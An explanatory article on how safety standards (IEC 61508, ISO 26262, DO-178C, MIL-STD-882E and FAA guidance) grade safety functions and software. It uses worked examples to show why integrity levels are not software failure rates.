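# Safety integrity levels and the probability of software failure: why standards hedge, and what this means for AI reliability targets

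## What is a safety integrity level, and where do its numbers come from?

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade for how dependably a safety function must work. Engineers who build chemical plants, trains, aircraft, cars and weapons use such grades to decide how much care and money to spend on a function, so an emergency shutdown gets more than a warning lamp. The best-known scheme has four grades, of which 4 is the strictest, and comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment. Aviation and the car industry use lettered grades. Many of the grades come with a number, such as one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. Engineers can check such a number against records for corroded valves and burnt-out relays. It is much harder to say what the number means for software, and most disputes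 about safety levels start with this difficulty.

### A tank, a valve and an acceptable accident

In a chemical plant, the pressure in a tank can climb until the steel bursts. This overpressure is a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm, and its risk combines how often harm would follow with how bad the harm would be. The plant reduces that risk with a safety function. When a sensor reads more than a set pressure, a logic unit opens a vent valve within a few seconds. A demand on the function occurs each time the pressure passes that limit. If the vent stays shut on a demand, it has failed dangerously. Opening for no reason loses some production but hurts nobody, so it doesn't count against the SIL.

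People have to decide how often the tank may burst, because no calculation settles it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) defines tolerable risk as the risk accepted "in a given context based on the current values of society". The inputs to that decision include the law, regulators' guidance and negotiation between the parties, and the limit is normally stricter for risk to the public than for risk to the plant's own workers. The tolerable risk then determines the tolerable failure rate, which is the highest frequency of dangerous failure that the safety function may have.

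Suppose that the pressure passes the limit once in 10 years, and that the owner and the regulator will accept 5 bursts in 100,000 years. Then:

required pfd = tolerable accident frequency ÷ demand rate = 0.00005 per year ÷ 0.1 per year = 0.0005

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the function fails when a demand occurs. Here the vent may stay shut in one overpressure out of 2,000, which makes it a SIL 3 function. IEC 61508 has one set of bands for functions that face at most one demand a year and another for functions that face more demands or work continuously, as a braking controller does.

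| SIL | Low demand: average pfd | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Ladkin explains in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* that the lower ends of the bands are caps on what anyone may claim, although read literally they would require a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands. Under the standard, nobody can claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system. According to IEC, these limits represent what complex systems could achieve at the time, though simple ones might do better.

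A SIL band is also less precise than the requirement it is based on. A vent with a pfd of 0.0009 falls within SIL 3, but with that vent the tank would burst nearly twice as often as the owner agreed to. So the engineer has to keep the required pfd of 0.0005 as well as the SIL.

The two columns roughly correspond. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, derives one from the other by taking a year as 10,000 hours. A function with one demand a year and a pfd of 10⁻⁴ allows one accident in 10,000 years, which is 10⁻⁸ per hour, the SIL 4 limit in the right-hand column. But a pfd has no units, while a failure rate is measured per hour, and the two are easy to confuse, as Redmill does in an example. In it, a plant goes wrong 10⁻² times an hour and the tolerable accident rate is 10⁻⁹ an hour. Redmill divides the second by the first, treats the resulting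 10⁻⁷ as an hourly rate, and arrives at SIL 2. The 10⁻⁷ is actually a pfd, a hundred times stricter than the best that IEC 61508 lets anyone claim. If a protection system failed unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, the next demand would come about 100 hours after the failure. Unless somebody found the fault first, accidents would therefore also happen at about 10⁻⁷ an hour, a hundred times the tolerable rate.

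Real allocations have more factors, because several things usually have to go wrong before anyone dies. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods* works through the example of a rotor that can overspeed and shatter its casing. The overspeed can start with a loss of load, which happens once a year, or with a failed speed controller or a failed clutch, each of which happens once in ten years. The control system catches nine in ten of the load losses and clutch failures, but it can't be counted as a defence against its own failure. Restricted access to the machine and one additional mitigation each cut the frequency by a further factor of ten. That leaves 2.1 deadly events in 1,000 years, against a tolerable 1 in 100,000 years, so a new safety function needs a pfd of about 0.005, or SIL 2. Analysts may count a defence only if it is independent of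 whatever started the chain of events, and recognizing when a defence is not independent takes a good deal of the skill.

### Two reasons for a vent to stay shut

The vent's spring may corrode, or a relay may burn out. Engineers call these random hardware failures. They come from wear, damage or defective parts, and engineers calculate their rate from records of thousands of similar parts. A programmer may also have entered the pressure limit in the wrong units. That would cause a systematic failure, which results from a mistake in specification, design or code and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software doesn't wear out, so all of its failures are systematic.

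The pfd due to random failures is simple to calculate. If a valve sticks once in 50 years on average, and a technician tests it every year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for about six months. The valve is therefore out of action about 1% of the time, so its pfd is about 0.01. IEC accepts that engineers can estimate the part of a function's integrity that concerns random failures reasonably well, and can divide it among subsystems using the ordinary rules of probability. But the distribution of systematic failures is hard to predict, and IEC advises using judgement to choose techniques that keep the uncertainty down.

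### One in a billion flight hours

A plant usually has more than one hazard that could kill someone, so the tolerable risk has to be divided among them. In one exercise from *Answers to Examples*, an appendix to *The Safety Critical Systems Handbook*, a site has ten sources of risk, so a tolerable death rate of 10⁻⁵ a year becomes 10⁻⁶ for each source. Aviation's most famous safety number was derived by the same kind of division.

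The history is in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on how makers of large airliners can show that their systems are safe. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority had to set requirements for Concorde. It put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. A new aircraft's systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

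The authority found it impractical to check that total, because doing so would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together. Instead it assumed, for convenience and without counting them, that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. A failure condition is a state of the whole aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of faults caused it. The FAA still treats 10⁻⁹ as approximate, and can accept a calculated value up to three times as high as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

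Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered whether a required failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is sensible by applying it to a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, that rate gives a chance of about 0.1 that at least one such failure ever happens. (This implies about 100 million flight hours, or 3,300 a year for each aircraft.) They thought the requirement not unreasonable, because the system would be one of many critical ones on board.

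By the same calculation, if an aircraft really had a hundred conditions, each exactly at its limit, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophes in those 30 years. The FAA, however, doesn't treat these limits as goals or forecasts for accident rates. It keeps them because aircraft designed under them have turned out acceptably safe in service. It also doesn't rely on the number alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, no matter how improbable the failure is. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough where experience shows that the condition can occur.

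### How severity sets a design assurance level

Aircraft engineers classify each failure condition by the severity of its worst effect. That class determines both how improbable the failure condition must be and the design assurance level (DAL), the grade for how rigorously the developers must work.

| Worst effect of the failure condition | Allowable probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|
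| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | No requirement | E |

In each row of the table, the number applies to the failure condition and the letter to the development work. The two share only a severity class, so the table doesn't imply that DAL A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The FAA provides the numbers only for what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. When Littlewood and Strigini quote the 10⁻⁹ requirement, they add in brackets that it excludes software faults. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, gives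 no failure rate for any of its levels.

### How three judgements set a car's level

In a car, much depends on whether the driver can rescue the situation, and on how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters. The automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) takes in both. Under ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the concept-phase part of the car standard ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event three times: for severity (S1, light injuries, to S3, injuries that people may well not survive), for exposure (E1, very low probability, to E4, high) and for controllability (C1, simple to control, to C3, difficult or impossible). For the worst severity, S3, the combinations come out like this:

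| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

QM stands for "quality management" and means that ordinary good practice is enough. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* gives the grid, in which each step down in severity lowers every entry by one grade. Adding up the three digits gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything less is QM. Only one of the 36 combinations reaches D. An airbag that goes off by itself is a typical D, while a brake light failure usually rates a B.

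The three ratings describe how much harm a failure of the function could cause, how often the car is in circumstances where a failure would be dangerous, and what the driver could do to prevent harm. None of them is a measured failure rate, so a designer can lower the grade without making anything more reliable, for instance by keeping a self-driving car out of the snow, which reduces exposure.

### Lining the schemes up

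Writers who compare industries often put all these grades on one scale of failures per hour. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) does this to give AI designers a rough guide to how reliable critical systems have to be. It places DAL A at 10⁻⁹, SIL 4 and ASIL D at 10⁻⁸, and DAL B, SIL 3 and ASILs B and C at 10⁻⁷, with lower grades at higher failure rates. Lohn admits that reading the levels as plain failure rates does the standards a disservice. The scale is still useful for comparing orders of magnitude, but parts of it need correcting.

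The IEC entries are right if read as the upper ends of the bands. The aviation figures are also right, but the FAA applies them to failure conditions of the aircraft, not to DALs. Lohn also puts DAL E at worse than 10⁻³, where the FAA has no probability requirement. The car figures are targets for random hardware failure only, so they don't cover mistakes in the software. ISO's hardware targets also begin at ASIL B, so Lohn's 10⁻⁶ for ASIL A has no counterpart.

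| Scheme | What sets the grade | Figure beside the strictest grade | What the figure applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, low demand (SIL 1–4) | Risk reduction needed | pfd below 10⁻⁴ | Dangerous failure of the safety function, per demand |
| IEC 61508, high demand or continuous (SIL 1–4) | Risk reduction needed | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | Dangerous failure of the safety function |
| Aviation (DAL E–A) | Severity of the worst effect | 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour | The aircraft-level failure condition |
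| ISO 26262 (ASIL A–D) | Severity, exposure and controllability | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | Random hardware failure |

ASIL D and SIL 4 share a figure but don't guarantee the same thing. Redmill complained in 2000 that people talked about SILs without naming the standard they meant, and that this usually caused misunderstanding. For example, the British car guidelines of the 1990s based SILs on controllability alone.

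### Levels belong to functions

In the tank example, SIL 3 applies to the whole function of venting the tank in time, which the sensor, logic unit and valve perform together. No valve is SIL 3 on its own. IEC has a separate term for parts, "systematic capability", which expresses how much confidence one can have that a part is sufficiently free of design mistakes for use in a function of a given level. A function built from such parts must still meet its target as a whole.

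In a simple chain, the sensor, the logic or the valve can each defeat the function, so their pfds add up and each must be below 0.0005. A single valve with a pfd of 0.01 can't meet that limit, but two such valves can if either is able to vent the tank. The chance of finding both stuck is a little over 1 in 10,000, provided that they fail independently.

The result depends mostly on that proviso. Suppose that one in twenty cases of a valve sticking has a cause that affects both valves at once, such as a bad batch of grease. These shared failures alone have a pfd of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which uses up the whole allowance. To deal with this, the FAA counts any set of failures that the maker cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and a single failure must not be catastrophic.

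Several standards also let designers combine components of lower grades to meet a higher one, similar to the trade they allow with probabilities. Lohn notes that car makers can meet ASIL D with two independent ASIL B components, or ASIL C with a B and an A. The 1996 version of the British defence standard 00-56, as Redmill describes it, allowed two independent SIL 3 components to make up a SIL 4 function, but the "combinator" that merged their outputs had to be SIL 4 itself because both outputs passed through it.

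Whether the trade is sound depends on the kind of failure. Duplicate hardware works very well against random failures, but the IEC warns that it does little against systematic ones such as software errors. If the two vents run the same program and its pressure limit is too high, neither will open when it should.

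## How do MIL-STD-882E and DO-178C grade software without a failure probability?

Neither MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, nor aviation's DO-178C requires developers to show how often their software fails. Both instead require a set amount of analysis and testing, which increases with the harm the software could do. The two standards set that amount in different ways. The stated reasons for leaving out a failure probability also differ, and people who cite the standards tend to confuse those reasons.

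### How the military rates a hazard

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) starts with a general method for all hazards. Engineers place each possible accident in one of four severity categories. Catastrophic means that somebody could die or suffer permanent total disability, or that the loss could reach $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability or an accident that puts three people in hospital. Marginal covers injuries that cause at least one lost day of work, and Negligible covers anything less. Engineers then choose a probability level, from Frequent to Improbable, and use a matrix to rate the risk as High, Serious, Medium or Low.

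At this stage, the Department generally prefers data on how often something happens to a verbal judgement, and an appendix offers example bands. Occasional runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, Remote from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, and Improbable is below 1 in a million. These bands should not be compared directly with aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, because the denominator can be flight hours, missile firings or the whole life of one item. A catastrophic accident rated Occasional or more likely counts as High risk. An Improbable one is still Medium, and only eliminating the hazard removes the risk rating.

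The probability step of this method doesn't work for software. The Department writes that determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". It reasons that software is generally specific to one application, so engineers can't estimate its reliability as they do for hardware. A new launch-control program, for example, has no service record from which to estimate a failure rate.

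That argument is good for new programs but weaker for a program that has done the same job unchanged for years. The word "generally" seems to allow for this, but the method has no separate route for such a program. Under the method, engineers should reassess how much control even an existing program has when they connect it to a larger group of systems, because the new connections may let it contribute to accidents that it couldn't cause before.

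### Control in place of probability

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers assign each software function to one of five control categories, based on how much control it has over dangerous hardware and whether anything else could intervene. They then combine the category with the severity of the possible accident, rather than with a probability of failure, to get the software criticality index, which runs from 1 (most critical) to 5 (no effect on safety).

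| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls the hardware, and nothing can reliably intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
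| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition; or informs critical decisions, with similar safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who needn't act on the information to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor provides safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

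The index sets the level of rigor, meaning the analysis and test tasks that the developers must perform. It also determines what happens if they don't finish them.

| Index | Required work | Risk to record if the work is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
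| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

Suppose a program ignites the rocket motors on a launcher. If it fires one while the crew is loading, people die, so the severity is catastrophic. If nothing can stop a wrong command in time, the program is autonomous and its index is 1. If the designers add one independent device that can detect a wrong command and cut the power before ignition, the program becomes semi-autonomous, but its index is still 1. To reach index 2, they have to do more, for example by making an operator complete each firing command with a key switch and by adding redundant, independent safeguards against every condition in which the motor could fire wrongly. The developers may then skip analysing the code, but they still have to analyse the requirements, architecture and design,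 and test in depth.

All three designs may use the same program, with the same mistakes in it, but they differ in how much else has to go wrong before those mistakes hurt anyone. The Department therefore warns that the criticality matrix doesn't assess risk, although it looks like the risk matrix. An index of 1 means that the program should get more of the checking budget, not that the design is unacceptable.

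### What becomes of unfinished work

Suppose the launcher's developers run out of money before they analyse the code of an index 1 function. They have to record its contribution to the system's risk as High and take it to the program manager, the official responsible for the project. The manager either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal assessment so that a more senior authority can accept the High risk. A representative of the people who will use the weapon must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

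High is also the label for a catastrophic accident with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more in the example bands. Unanalyzed software gets this label even though nobody has calculated that it is that dangerous. The rule discourages managers from skipping the analysis, because somebody would have to sign for the same label as a known hazard that is fairly likely to kill someone.

Completing the work doesn't earn an equally definite label. The Department expects the tasks to raise confidence in the software and reduce mistakes in it, and the safety engineers then judge the evidence. An appendix gives optional criteria for defects that the work uncovers. These depend mostly on how many independent interlocks or human actions could still prevent the defect from causing a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is High if none remain, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three.

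Counting barriers is quick, but it can rank designs wrongly. Three independent interlocks that each fail one time in 10 would let through one wrong command in 1,000. A single interlock that fails one time in 10,000 would let through a tenth as many, yet by this count it would be rated Serious risk and the three-interlock design Low risk. The appendix is only guidance, so engineers who know how reliable their interlocks are can and should use that knowledge.

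This method is from the 2012 edition. The Department has been working on a revision, MIL-STD-882F, so anyone applying these tables should check which edition their contract names.

### How DO-178C turns a level into work

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as one acceptable way to comply with the rules for airborne software, so aircraft makers don't have to use it. But a company that does must follow it in all applicable respects.

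The DAL, which DO-178C calls the software level, depends on the worst failure condition to which the software could contribute. *RTCA DO-178C 机载系统和设备认证中的软件注意事项*, a posting of the standard's second chapter in English and Chinese, describes how analysts assign it. They consider both what happens if the program stops working and what happens if it does the wrong thing. If several programs share a computer, each can have its own level only if the developers can show that none can corrupt another's data or take its processor time. Otherwise the strictest level applies to all of them. If two separated programs must both misbehave to cause the failure condition, analysts may take that into account, provided that the programs' requirements and designs are independent enough.

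The level then determines how many objectives the developers must meet, and for how many of them somebody other than the developer must do the checking. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing avionics software, counts them as follows:

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need independent checking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |

Going from level B to level A adds only two objectives, but twelve more objectives need independent checking. The allowable probability of the aircraft's failure condition falls by a factor of a hundred over the same step. Nothing in the counts corresponds to that factor, and nobody derived the extra checks from a calculation of how many failures they would prevent.

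The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists ten tables of objectives. One covers planning and another development, from requirements to finished code. Five cover verification, which means checking each work product against the one before it, testing the program, and checking the tests themselves. The other three cover version and change control, quality assurance, and dealings with the certification authority. A note in DO-178C's verification chapter lists what receives less emphasis at the lower levels, including checks on source code and architecture, tests with abnormal inputs, and overlapping checks that could each catch the same kind of error.

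DO-178C requires more test coverage at stricter levels. Suppose it applied to the vent program on the chemical tank, and the program opened the vent if the pressure was high and the sensor was healthy. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level B, they must also make the decision come out both ways, so that the vent opens in one test and stays shut in another. At level A, they must also show that each of the two conditions can change the result by itself. That takes three tests, one with both conditions true and one with each of them false in turn.

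All three tests would still pass if someone had written the wrong pressure limit into the requirements. DO-178C's tests are based on the requirements, and system engineers usually check that the system's requirements are right outside the software process. The work shows that a program meets its specification, which is only part of showing that it is safe.

A program can also enter service with known faults. The FAA notes that developers must list every open problem in their final summary, explain its possible effect on safety and justify leaving it open. The authority considers that list when deciding whether to approve the software. Under the military procedure, missing work becomes a risk for an official to accept, whereas an aircraft maker that wants to replace a planned activity needs the authority to approve the substitute.

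### What the two texts support

People cite these standards for three claims of very different strength:

- A software level doesn't mean a failure rate.
- Nobody can estimate the failure rate of critical software well enough to rely on it.
- Software failure has no probability at all.

An engineer could accept that a level isn't a failure rate and still reject the other two claims. She might run a program long enough to estimate that it fails about once in 10,000 hours, and agree that she couldn't have got that estimate from the program's level.

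DO-178C states in section 2.3 that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", so safety analysts can't use rates based on levels the way they use hardware failure rates. The military similarly warns against confusing criticality with risk. Even so, Rapita Systems includes a "Failure rate" column in its table of levels, with 10⁻⁹ beside level A, much as Lohn does, although that figure applies to the aircraft's failure condition, not to its software.

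MIL-STD-882E mainly supports the claim about estimates. If determining a probability is "difficult at best", there is presumably a probability to determine. DO-178C also has a passage on estimates, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). RTCA offers no guidance there on predicting reliability from measures of development, such as a program's structure or the rate at which testers find defects, because the methods available at the time of writing "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

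This passage describes the state of the art in 2011, and it covers only predictions from development data, not estimates made by running the finished program. Daniels and Tudor read DO-178C as rejecting hardware-style statistics for software in general, but the passage doesn't go that far. It is also in the standard's part on alternative methods, which in the FAA's outline includes a section on product service history. A maker can at least propose a program's service record as evidence, but needs the authority's agreement in each case.

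FAA officials may hold a broader view than the text. Ellims (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, recounts a long discussion with the heads of an FAA certification panel. According to the message, they left software failure rates out of certification because they didn't believe anyone could calculate them reliably. This account is second-hand and informal, but it fits the FAA's written practice of asking for numbers only where it considers a contributor to a hazard statistically controllable. Doubting that people can calculate a failure rate reliably doesn't imply that software has no failure rate.

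Neither standard supports the claim that software failure has no probability. Daniels and Tudor come closest to making it. They report that mechanical engineers who want a number for a program's reliability tend not to be satisfied with the answer that it is either 1 or 0, meaning that a program is either right or wrong and doesn't wear out. But much of their case is about bad assumptions in reliability models, such as the assumption that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. That is a reason to distrust the estimates, and someone who thinks software failures do have a probability could agree with it.

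The sentence that Lohn quotes from DO-178C supports less than any of these claims. It comes from section 2.3.1, which describes how a software error can lead to a failure of the aircraft. There RTCA writes that "the likelihood that the software contains an error" is impossible to quantify "in the same way as for random hardware failures". Lohn leaves out the second "the", which doesn't change the meaning. The sentence is about whether a program contains an error, and a program can contain one for decades without failing if the conditions that trigger it never arise. It also rules out only the hardware method of quantifying that likelihood, so some other method might work. Section 2.3 is better evidence that DO-178C levels aren't failure rates. Lohn's other quotation, about historical data, matches section 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E word for word.

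### Software in a fault tree

Safety analysts sometimes still need a probability of software failure to complete a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could cause it. As with the valves on the tank, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of independent events that must all happen, and adds them where any one event is enough. One of these events may be "software gives wrong command".

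Suppose that a program could wrongly order an engine's thrust reverser to open in flight, and that a mechanical lock holds the reverser shut. The lock fails on one flight in 100,000, and each flight lasts an hour. Disaster requires both a wrong command and a failed lock:

probability of disaster per flight = probability of a wrong command × 10⁻⁵

A cautious analyst sets the probability of a wrong command to 1. The probability of the catastrophic condition is then 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the 10⁻⁹ that the FAA allows, so the designers have to add another independent lock that fails no more than once in 10,000 flights. The 1 is an assumption rather than an estimate. It treats the program as if it gave the wrong command on every flight, so the hardware has to prevent the catastrophe. This adds expense and weight, but the safety of the aircraft no longer depends on a guess about the code.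 The military's count of interlocks rests on the same reasoning, since it assumes the defect has occurred and counts the barriers that remain. The extra lock must not share the program's weakness. If it were electronic and ran its own program, the analyst would have to assign that program a 1 as well, and the lock would not reduce the calculated risk.

Suppose an analyst copies 10⁻⁹ from the level A row of a vendor's table and uses it as the software's failure probability. The calculated probability of disaster becomes 10⁻¹⁴, and the aircraft appears to meet its target even without the lock. Section 2.3 of DO-178C is meant to prevent this mistake.

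The calculation can also run backwards. Dividing the target of 10⁻⁹ by the lock's 10⁻⁵ gives the limit for the program, which is a wrong command on at most one flight in 10,000. This is a reasonable requirement and far less strict than 10⁻⁹, but it would be a mistake to read it later as a finding about how often the program fails.

Where the program alone can cause the disaster, setting its failure probability to 1 is useless because the whole tree then comes out at 1, so aviation analysts leave the software out of the sum. Ellims understood from the FAA discussion that the 10⁻⁹ figure applies only to hardware, while software has to satisfy DO-178C and the FAA's audits. Leaving software out is the same as giving it a failure probability of 0. If the hardware contributes 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, the tree shows 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, even if the program causes the same disaster once in 10 million hours and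 the true figure is about 250 times higher. An analyst who reports the total should therefore state next to it that it covers hardware only.

The required work is then the only evidence for the program's safety, and regulators have disagreed about whether it is enough. Daniels and Tudor report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) won't accept development assurance and quality assurance as the only defence against a common error that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls. One of them attended the meeting where EASA explained its position. EASA promotes dissimilar software, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job, but requires only independence. The FAA disagreed, and in 2022 the two agencies were still trying to reconcile their positions. Daniels and Tudor doubt that dissimilar programs protect as much as EASA hopes, because the teams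 normally work from the same requirements, and a mistake in those will appear in every version.

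## How do other standards combine a target rate with unquantified software?

Aviation standards set failure rates for the aircraft and levels for the software, so a careful reader can distinguish the two. This is harder in IEC 61508, which assigns each safety function a SIL with a corresponding band of failure rates, then applies the same SIL to any software that helps perform the function. Yet the programmers work through tables of recommended techniques and never have to demonstrate a failure rate. The railway and car industries do something similar. Medical and nuclear engineers do assign software a failure rate, but it is an assumption or an upper limit that nobody measured.

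### A probability with one part missing

Two definitions in IEC 61508 cause much of the trouble. Safety integrity is the probability that a system satisfactorily performs its safety functions under stated conditions and within a stated time. Software safety integrity is the part of this that concerns dangerous systematic failures "attributable to software". Together, the definitions suggest that software safety integrity is also a probability, or at least a contribution to one. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find "some confusion" here.

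Part of the confusion comes from the word "dangerous", which appears only in the second definition. In the paper's example, a sensor on a chemical reactor briefly reports a temperature spike that never happened. The program should open a relief valve and start the emergency cooling, but it does nothing. The reactor is running normally, so nobody is in danger and the failure doesn't count against software safety integrity, but it does count against the probability that the software performs its function. Two engineers following the standard could therefore get different failure counts from the same log.

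The bigger problem is that the target for the whole function implies a failure rate for the program that nobody chose. The vent on the chemical tank may fail in at most 0.0005 of overpressures. If the sensor and valves account for 0.0003 of that and the logic unit's hardware for another 0.0001, subtraction leaves 0.0001 for the program, or one failure in 10,000 overpressures.

Ladkin and Littlewood argue that software always inherits a reliability requirement in this way, so anyone who claims the function meets its SIL must show that the software meets its share of the requirement. IEC 61508 doesn't require that demonstration. Ladkin and Littlewood thought it should be routine, but knew of very few cases where anyone had given an assessor an adequate one. The standard's annex on statistical evaluation covers only software that already exists.

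In *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, the equipment maker Omron reprints a Q&A in which the IEC explains that software has no SIL in isolation. "SIL 3 software" is shorthand for software developed with techniques suited to a particular function at SIL 3. Engineers generally have to assess such software qualitatively, but the vent's target still covers overpressures in which a software fault keeps it shut.

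In the draft of the third edition, IEC (2025) acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but lets a maker claim that the target "can be considered to be achieved" if the maker has met all the standard's requirements. For software, the rate is a convention, because the maker can treat it as met without evidence that the program fails that rarely. IEC bases the requirements on industrial experience and judgement.

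In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found it "astonishing" that the people who rely on IEC 61508 still hadn't agreed what following the practices for a given SIL lets anyone claim about a system's dependability. They also thought that standards of this kind confuse a bound on the failure rate with confidence in that bound. A single grade can't express both levels of confidence if, for example, an assessor is 99% sure that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands but only 60% sure that it fails less than once in 10,000.

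### What the techniques tables ask for

Each row of an IEC 61508 table names a technique, and each column shows how strongly IEC recommends it at one SIL and how thoroughly the team must apply it. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, reproduces several of the tables for complete electronic systems. These rows come from the one for final validation:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
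|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | Mandatory, low | Mandatory, low | Mandatory, medium | Mandatory, high |
| Functional testing | Highly recommended, high | Highly recommended, high | Highly recommended, high | Highly recommended, high |
| Expanded functional testing | No recommendation | Highly recommended, low | Highly recommended, medium | Highly recommended, high |
| Statistical testing | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended, medium | Recommended, high |
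| Field experience | Recommended, low | Recommended, low | Recommended, medium | Not recommended |

"Low" and "high" refer to how effective the technique has to be. For expanded functional testing, low effectiveness requires the team to check that the safety functions still work when a faulty process holds the inputs in an abnormal state. High effectiveness also requires tests of unusual, even very rare, input changes, such as an instant jump in the tank's pressure reading from normal to maximum.

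Statistical testing runs the system on inputs drawn as they would occur in service. It is the listed technique most likely to produce a failure rate, but IEC only recommends it, even at SIL 4. IEC recommends functional testing more strongly than that at SIL 1.

Part 3 of the IEC standard has separate tables for software, covering each stage from the safety requirements to later modifications. As with DO-178C's objectives, nobody calculated how many failures the extra work at stricter grades prevents.

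### Systematic capability

IEC grades the parts of a system by systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4, and each grade matches a SIL. A part's grade holds only if the user follows its safety manual. A temperature transmitter with SC 2, for example, has enough systematic capability for a SIL 2 function.

Reeve's specimen data sheet for a position sensor shows how the grade differs from a rate. The sheet gives the sensor an average pfd of 0.0094, which comes from its random hardware failures. It also lists "SC 2", with no probability attached. A more durable circuit would lower the pfd but would not change the SC grade.

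A maker usually earns the grade by following the full development process with the prescribed techniques. It can instead argue that the part is proven in use, meaning that its service record is good enough, or meet a separate set of requirements for software that already exists. An independent assessor then examines the evidence, which Reeve warns takes some qualitative judgement.

The rules for combining parts are much stricter than the rules for combining probabilities. Adding a second, independent valve to the tank improved the pfd about a hundredfold. Two sufficiently independent parts with SC 2 make a combination with SC 3, but ten of them still make only SC 3, because IEC never allows more than one level above the weakest part. That caution is sensible, since separate teams can make the same mistake, but no calculation shows that a second design is worth exactly one level.

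Reeve suggests that engineers combining parts into a subsystem check the hardware arrangement first, then the systematic capability, and then add up the pfds. In one of his examples, the hardware arrangement would allow SIL 4, but the parts' systematic capability limits the subsystem to SIL 3. So a weak development process can rule out a SIL without changing the calculated pfd, because systematic capability isn't part of the sum.

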